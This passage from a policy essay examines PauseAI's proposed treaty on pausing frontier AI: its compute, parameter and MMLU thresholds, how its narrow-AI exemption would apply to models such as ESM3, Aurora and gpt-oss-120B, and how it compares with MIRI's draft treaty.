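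Grace seems right that a permanent halt is unlikely. Earlier AI winters ended, and by wolajacy's account computing would keep getting cheaper during the next one, so each year it would take less investment to start again. Better algorithms, which wolajacy leaves out, also let developers do more with the same chips. But nuclear power shows that people can remember a valuable technology and still leave it mostly unbuilt for a generation. A pause could drag on for decades, particularly if its conditions are as demanding as the ones Elmore and De Simone propose. Other supporters of a pause have planned for a restart. If China refused to agree to a slowdown, Lifland, for example, would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without losing to China.

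### The worlds that earlier technologies ended

Grace's argument assumes that extinction would be far worse than any delay, as does PauseAI's case for treating AI as the one technology worth stopping. Barnett's second argument is that AI isn't unique even in this respect, because major technologies have always destroyed what people at the time thought of as the world.

Barnett's example is farming. To a band of hunter-gatherers, their culture was the whole world, and the spread of agriculture brought war, slavery and the disappearance of entire peoples. By their standards it was an existential catastrophe. Yet humanity continued, and Barnett is glad that it took up farming. He thinks people today make a similar mistake when they treat the end of the human species as the end of everything. In his view, AI developers are creating a new class of sapient beings whose friendships, discoveries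 and joys will matter as much as ours. He expects humans and AIs to live together peacefully and considers extinction unlikely. If AIs did turn violent, he thinks it would be a terrible tragedy but would not destroy all value in the universe.

This argument assumes that AIs would have experiences and lives worth something. A commenter pointed out that machines which killed everyone to make more paperclips would be poor successors to humanity, however much they enjoyed the paperclips. Even if AI civilisation turned out to be magnificent, that would not make up for the deaths of the people it killed.

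Another commenter objected to the farming example, observing that the first farmers expected their children to eat the bread and would probably have refused to farm if they had foreseen invasion and replacement. A third added that most hunter-gatherers never chose farming, because farmers outnumbered them and then drove them out or killed them. Barnett conceded that our ancestors understood the bargain less well than we do, but replied that it was still a good one in hindsight. He also accepted that most people alive today have no direct part in the decision to develop AI.

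Those concessions help PauseAI, because hunter-gatherers who knew what was coming and could have stopped it would have had excellent reasons to do so. Present-day humans are in the same position, except that some of us have been warned. Barnett's comparison may persuade someone who already cares as much about future AIs as about living people, but it gives everyone else a reason to take the warning seriously.

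### An accelerationist case for slowing down

Some enthusiasts want frontier AI to develop more slowly because they want AI to succeed. The day after Amodei's September essay, the writer Venkatesh Rao published *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* (Rao, 2026) in his newsletter, and O'Reilly, a publisher of technical books, ran it nine days later. The title would have sounded like a contradiction a year earlier. The subtitle, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI", adapts the military saying "slow is smooth, smooth is fast", which means that people who move carefully finish sooner because they have fewer mistakes to correct.

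The saying could apply to AI. A serious accident might lead frightened governments to ban far more than a careful slowdown would have delayed, and for much longer. Nuclear power is again the obvious precedent. An accelerationist can accept this argument without believing that AI might cause human extinction, as long as going slower makes such accidents less likely.

Others reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. *We Should Slow Down* (2026) predicts enormous technological progress in a very short time and argues for easing off a little so that fragile institutions can adapt. According to *The Pacing of the Frontier*, almost everyone who signed an open letter in favour of pacing wants better doctors, science and chatbots.

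Many people who favour pacing reject a pause for reasons that accelerationists would recognise. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume from a worse position. He prefers to let development run faster when security is good and slower when institutions can't cope, though he admits nobody has yet worked out how. An accelerationist could therefore agree with Rao's subtitle, support the kind of slowdown Amodei wants, and still oppose PauseAI's treaty.

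## What the proposal would restrict and what it would leave alone

PauseAI's promise to leave other technology alone depends on its exemption for narrow AI. The group has published versions of its proposed treaty terms dated October 2024, February 2025 and April 2026. The first two are nearly identical, and both contain the exemption and the thresholds for the ban.

### Three tests for a banned model

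Countries that signed the treaty would let companies train powerful general AI systems only if someone could guarantee their safety. In the October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) applied this rule to systems "more powerful than GPT-4", which it defined as any model that meets at least one of three tests:

- It has more than 10¹² (a trillion) parameters.
- Its training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP.
- Its developers can expect it to be more capable than GPT-4.

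By February 2025, PauseAI had rewritten the third test as an expected score above 86% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with about 16,000 questions in 57 subjects, from law to physics. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023, so the new wording made the test easier to apply but hardly changed the standard.

These limits are low by the standards of 2026. By 2025, companies had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4, according to MIRI's *Summary* of a draft treaty. (MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a Californian non-profit that has long warned about superintelligence.) The European Union's AI Act also uses the 10²⁵ threshold, but only to give developers extra duties. California's law on frontier models, SB 53, has a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP.

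A treaty with PauseAI's numbers would therefore stop companies from training new models much weaker than today's best, as well as models that surpass today's best. People could presumably go on using existing models, although PauseAI wants an international agency to approve deployments and doesn't say whether that includes models already on the market. PauseAI says in its FAQ that the pause would ban only the largest general-purpose systems, but that description fits the first two tests better than the third, which a model of ordinary size can now meet.

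Directly after the tests, PauseAI says its rule "does not target narrow AI systems", and gives the example of software that diagnoses cancer from images. It does not define "narrow".

### Why "narrow" has no definition

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* explains that the group wants to restrict models that can manipulate people, plan strategically and write code, but not the image classifiers in self-driving cars or medical diagnosis. PauseAI deliberately leaves an exemption for "narrow" AI out of the treaty, because developers would have a strong incentive to stretch the word. It relies on the three tests instead.

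In another version of the same page, PauseAI gives a different reason, which is that a narrow model may become dangerous as it gets better at its task, because it often improves by learning more about the world. A very powerful image generator might produce pictures of working computer code, for example. Large language models, too, learn only to predict the next word. PauseAI adds that virtually all the narrow models it wants to protect are too small to be affected by the restrictions.

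Both reasons are sensible. A company could describe a powerful programming model as a narrow tool for writing software, and a court would have trouble disagreeing. But without a definition, the exemption protects a developer only as long as the model stays small. The February 2025 version makes this clearer than the earlier one by using the three tests to define "general AI models". Under that definition, a protein model with two trillion parameters would count as general regardless of its capabilities.

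Of the three tests, only the exam score has much to do with generality. Parameters and FLOP measure size, and a program that reads scans can't answer questions about contract law however large it becomes. PauseAI could protect narrow systems by banning only models that are both very large and able to pass the exam. But developers could then build smaller models that are more capable than GPT-4, which PauseAI added the third test to prevent.

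### Clauses with a wider reach

Several of PauseAI's other demands apply to "AI models" or "AI systems" in general, and the exemption for narrow systems isn't attached to them. Some are for immediate adoption:

- The international agency would have to approve new training runs for models "above a certain size (e.g. 1 billion parameters)".
- It would also approve deployments, after testing models for dangerous capabilities.
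- Countries would ban training on copyrighted material.
- The makers of a model would be liable for crimes that people commit with it.

A billion parameters is very little. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion. By a common rule of thumb, a language model with one billion parameters should train on about 20 billion tokens, which takes

6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the draft treaty that MIRI's summary condenses, 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP. At that speed, a single H100 could train the billion-parameter model in about a day and a half. A graduate student could rent the chip for that long for less than the price of a bicycle, but would still need permission from an international agency.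 PauseAI offers the threshold only as an example, so negotiators might choose a higher one. Needing approval is also much less restrictive than a ban if the agency works quickly.

The ban on training AI on copyrighted material may restrict even more. PauseAI writes that it would help with copyright problems, slow the growth of inequality and slow progress towards superintelligence. As worded, it makes no exception for copyright owners or for material they have licensed, so a newspaper could not train a search tool on its own archive. PauseAI probably means material used without permission, but even then the ban would apply to many translation and speech-recognition systems that are not generally considered dangerous.

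PauseAI lists its other far-reaching measures under long-term policy and asks only that governments "consider" them. They are meant for a time when someone could train a potential superintelligence for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. Governments might then limit the publication of more efficient training algorithms and of methods that improve the performance of existing models. They might also limit improvements in hardware, including lithography (the process that prints circuits on chips), chip design, photonic chips (which compute with light), and quantum computing.

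PauseAI (2026) kept both options in the April 2026 version and defended the first by pointing to biosecurity, where it says limits on publishing dangerous research have worked quite well. The comparison is only partly helpful, because withholding instructions for making a deadlier virus deprives few people of anything useful, while an efficient training algorithm is useful to almost everyone who works with AI. PauseAI's own example of a sudden leap is the transformer, the network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that now underlies nearly all large language models. Biologists and weather forecasters also use transformers, so a government that suppressed the 2017 paper would have held back their narrow systems along with chatbots.

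The hardware limits would also affect technology other than AI. Better lithography also makes phones and laptops faster, and physicists want quantum computers mainly for simulating molecules and materials. If governments adopted these limits in full, PauseAI could no longer claim that other technology was untouched.

It's harder to say how distant that prospect is. PauseAI's page on how a pause might go wrong supports pausing relevant hardware improvements and relevant algorithms, whether or not people could build superintelligence at home yet. Its reason is hardware overhang. The amount of computing a dollar buys used to double every two and a half years. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty. If governments then lifted the pause all at once, AI might advance faster than anyone could manage. This is a good reason to worry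 about chips during a long pause, but it turns a measure for the distant future into something close to a present demand. The word "relevant" limits that demand somewhat, though PauseAI doesn't explain which improvements would count.

PauseAI has a fallback if countries don't sign a treaty. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips using lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. PauseAI's *Theory of Change* says the whole AI industry would have to pause if any one of these three companies did, and proposes lobbying them and the governments with influence over them. TSMC also makes processors for phones and cars, so the effects would depend greatly on whether it stopped making only AI chips or all advanced chips. PauseAI surely means only AI chips, but halting their supply would still affect hospitals and weather services, which buy them too.

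### How the rules would apply to real models

Most image classifiers would be unaffected. CheXNet, which Stanford researchers built in 2017 to detect pneumonia and other diseases in chest X-rays, has fewer than 10 million parameters, about a hundredth of the number at which its developers would need approval.

But medical models have grown. Virchow2G, which researchers at Paige and Microsoft presented in 2024, analyses microscope images of tissue and underlies tools that detect cancer. At 1.9 billion parameters, it is large enough that its developers would need the agency's approval to train it, even though it does the job PauseAI chose to illustrate the exemption.

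The same clause applies to Microsoft's Aurora, a model with 1.3 billion parameters that forecasts weather and air pollution, and to ESM3, a model with 98 billion parameters for designing proteins. The company EvolutionaryScale trained ESM3 with about 1.07 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a tenth of PauseAI's limit, so the ban itself would not affect ESM3.

Language models would face tighter restrictions. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B, a 117-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. Scher and colleagues estimate that training it took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Both figures are well under the proposal's size limits. But OpenAI reported that the model scored 90% on MMLU, so the February 2025 version of the proposal would forbid anyone to train such a model today unless they could guarantee its safety.

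| Model | Use | Parameters | Needs approval (above 1 billion) | Banned unless guaranteed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet | chest X-rays | under 10 million | no | no |
| Aurora | weather | 1.3 billion | yes | no |
| Virchow2G | cancer tissue | 1.9 billion | yes | no |
| ESM3 | protein design | 98 billion | yes | no |
| gpt-oss-120B | general language | 117 billion | yes | yes, by its MMLU score |

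The copyright clause would probably make little difference to Aurora and ESM3, because copyright doesn't usually protect weather measurements or protein sequences, but it would be a serious obstacle for any language model.

PauseAI's central claim holds up in this check because the ban would not apply to any of the four narrow systems. But three of them would need a permit, which is a larger burden than the word "exempt" suggests.

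Many specialised tools are now general models that a company has fine-tuned, or trained further, for one job, such as summarising medical records. PauseAI does not explain whether fine-tuning would be legal when the original model scores above 86%. Read strictly, the proposal would forbid it, because fine-tuning is a form of training and the result is still a general model. That would block much of the adaptation of existing models that might sustain growth during a pause.

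### A line that has to move

The compute limit has another weakness, which is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take

10²⁵ / 6 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP after one year, and
10²⁵ / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10²³ FLOP after two.

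If the treaty kept its limit at 10²⁵ FLOP, then two years later a company could legally train a model that would have needed 3.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start, so the limit would no longer stop the systems it was meant to stop.

If the agency lowered the limit at the same pace, it would soon restrict systems that nobody wanted to ban. The limit would fall to the training compute of ESM3, a protein model, after about fifteen months, and after two years ESM3 would exceed it almost fourfold. A protein model does not become more dangerous because language models need less compute to train, but a limit based only on FLOP would restrict it anyway. MIRI also cites an older estimate that puts the gain at about threefold a year, and at that rate the limit would still reach ESM3 in about two years.

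Efficiency has the opposite effect on the exam test. As training becomes cheaper, more companies and eventually hobbyists can build a model that scores above 86%, so a fixed score covers more developers over time. A practical drawback is that, as PauseAI admits, it's hard to predict what a model can do before anyone has trained it. MIRI would also prefer to limit capabilities directly, but it uses FLOP because a developer can count them in advance. By the time anyone has measured a dangerous model's abilities, it may be too late.

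This is why both organisations want to restrict research as well as training. If nobody found better algorithms, the compute limit could stay where it was and ESM3 would remain legal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. They warn that if such gains continued, home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they think monitoring them would be wrong. A decades-long pause would therefore have to restrict either research or ever smaller models, and either would affect narrow AI to some extent.

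### Chips and robots

Matthew Barnett's argument about growth implies that the exemption would save little, and he has also pointed to a more direct harm. Many supporters of a pause want to limit the supply of AI chips, which would make chips more expensive for everyone, including companies that train robots. Barnett accepts that robotics would be harmed less than language models, because it mainly lacks data about how objects move and feel. But one of the main ways to get such data is to simulate robots on a computer, which takes a lot of chips.

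How far Barnett's objection applies to PauseAI depends on which of its measures governments adopt. Under its treaty, inspectors would track chips, which would not make them scarce. A ban on frontier training might make chips cheaper for a while, since AI companies would need fewer. The objection is much stronger against a halt in the supply chain or a freeze on better hardware. Robot makers would then have to keep using the same chips, and simulating anything as complicated as a kitchen would stay expensive.

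The rules may also affect robots indirectly, because some developers build a robot's controls on a language model so that it can follow spoken instructions. If that model passes the exam test, nobody could train a new one during the pause, and it's unclear whether developers could adapt an existing one.

### Exemptions in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft treaty, which has fifteen articles with detailed notes, is a better guide to what an exemption would look like in law. It is stricter than PauseAI's proposal in most respects. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of PauseAI's limit, and runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no permission, so the draft is more lenient than PauseAI towards small projects. The billion-parameter language model that a student could train in a day and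 a half would use about an eightieth of 10²² FLOP.

It also covers some matters that PauseAI leaves open. Developers could continue to train existing models, up to 10²³ FLOP, which would leave considerable room for fine-tuning. A technical body could authorise exceptions for "self-driving vehicles, medical technology" and other activities that its director considers safe, including some training runs above the ban's threshold. A separate article permits and encourages research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate modelling and "robotics for specific tasks", as long as it does not advance general abilities. Scher and colleagues concede that their definition of AI may be too broad, and want to revise it to clearly exclude spellcheckers and image recognition.

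These exceptions would matter for models like ESM3, whose training took slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft encourages research on drug discovery, but it would ban a new model of that size unless the developers obtained an exception. The technical body "may" grant one but does not have to, and either the United States or China could veto its decision. A company planning to spend tens of millions of dollars on a protein model might not want to depend on both governments remaining cooperative.

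MIRI is more restrictive than PauseAI on hardware. From the start, its draft would control research into more powerful or efficient AI chips and better ways of manufacturing them, and some of that research could be banned outright. The draft would also let the governing council cap the number of AI chips that factories produce each year, leaving enough for replacements and modest growth in approved uses. Barnett has this kind of limit in mind. Scher and colleagues expect monitoring production to cause little disruption to other chips, since inspectors can easily tell an AI chip from a phone processor. But factories make both with some of the same processes, so a freeze on better manufacturing could slow progress in phones too.

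MIRI acknowledges these drawbacks more openly than PauseAI does. Scher and colleagues write that the agreement "forgoes beneficial AI capabilities" and that their limits on research would have to be fairly broad within AI, though they hope the damage outside it would be negligible.

PauseAI's leaders do not expect to draft the final treaty themselves. In its 2026 appeal for funds, PauseAI described policy drafting as mainly the job of organisations such as MIRI. It also said that with about $1 million a year its hires would include a policy director to make its demands "rigorous". If a pause ever comes, the exemption for narrow AI will probably be closer to MIRI's version than to PauseAI's. Makers of cancer classifiers would then have clearer rules than PauseAI now offers them, but makers of the largest scientific models would depend on officials to grant exceptions.
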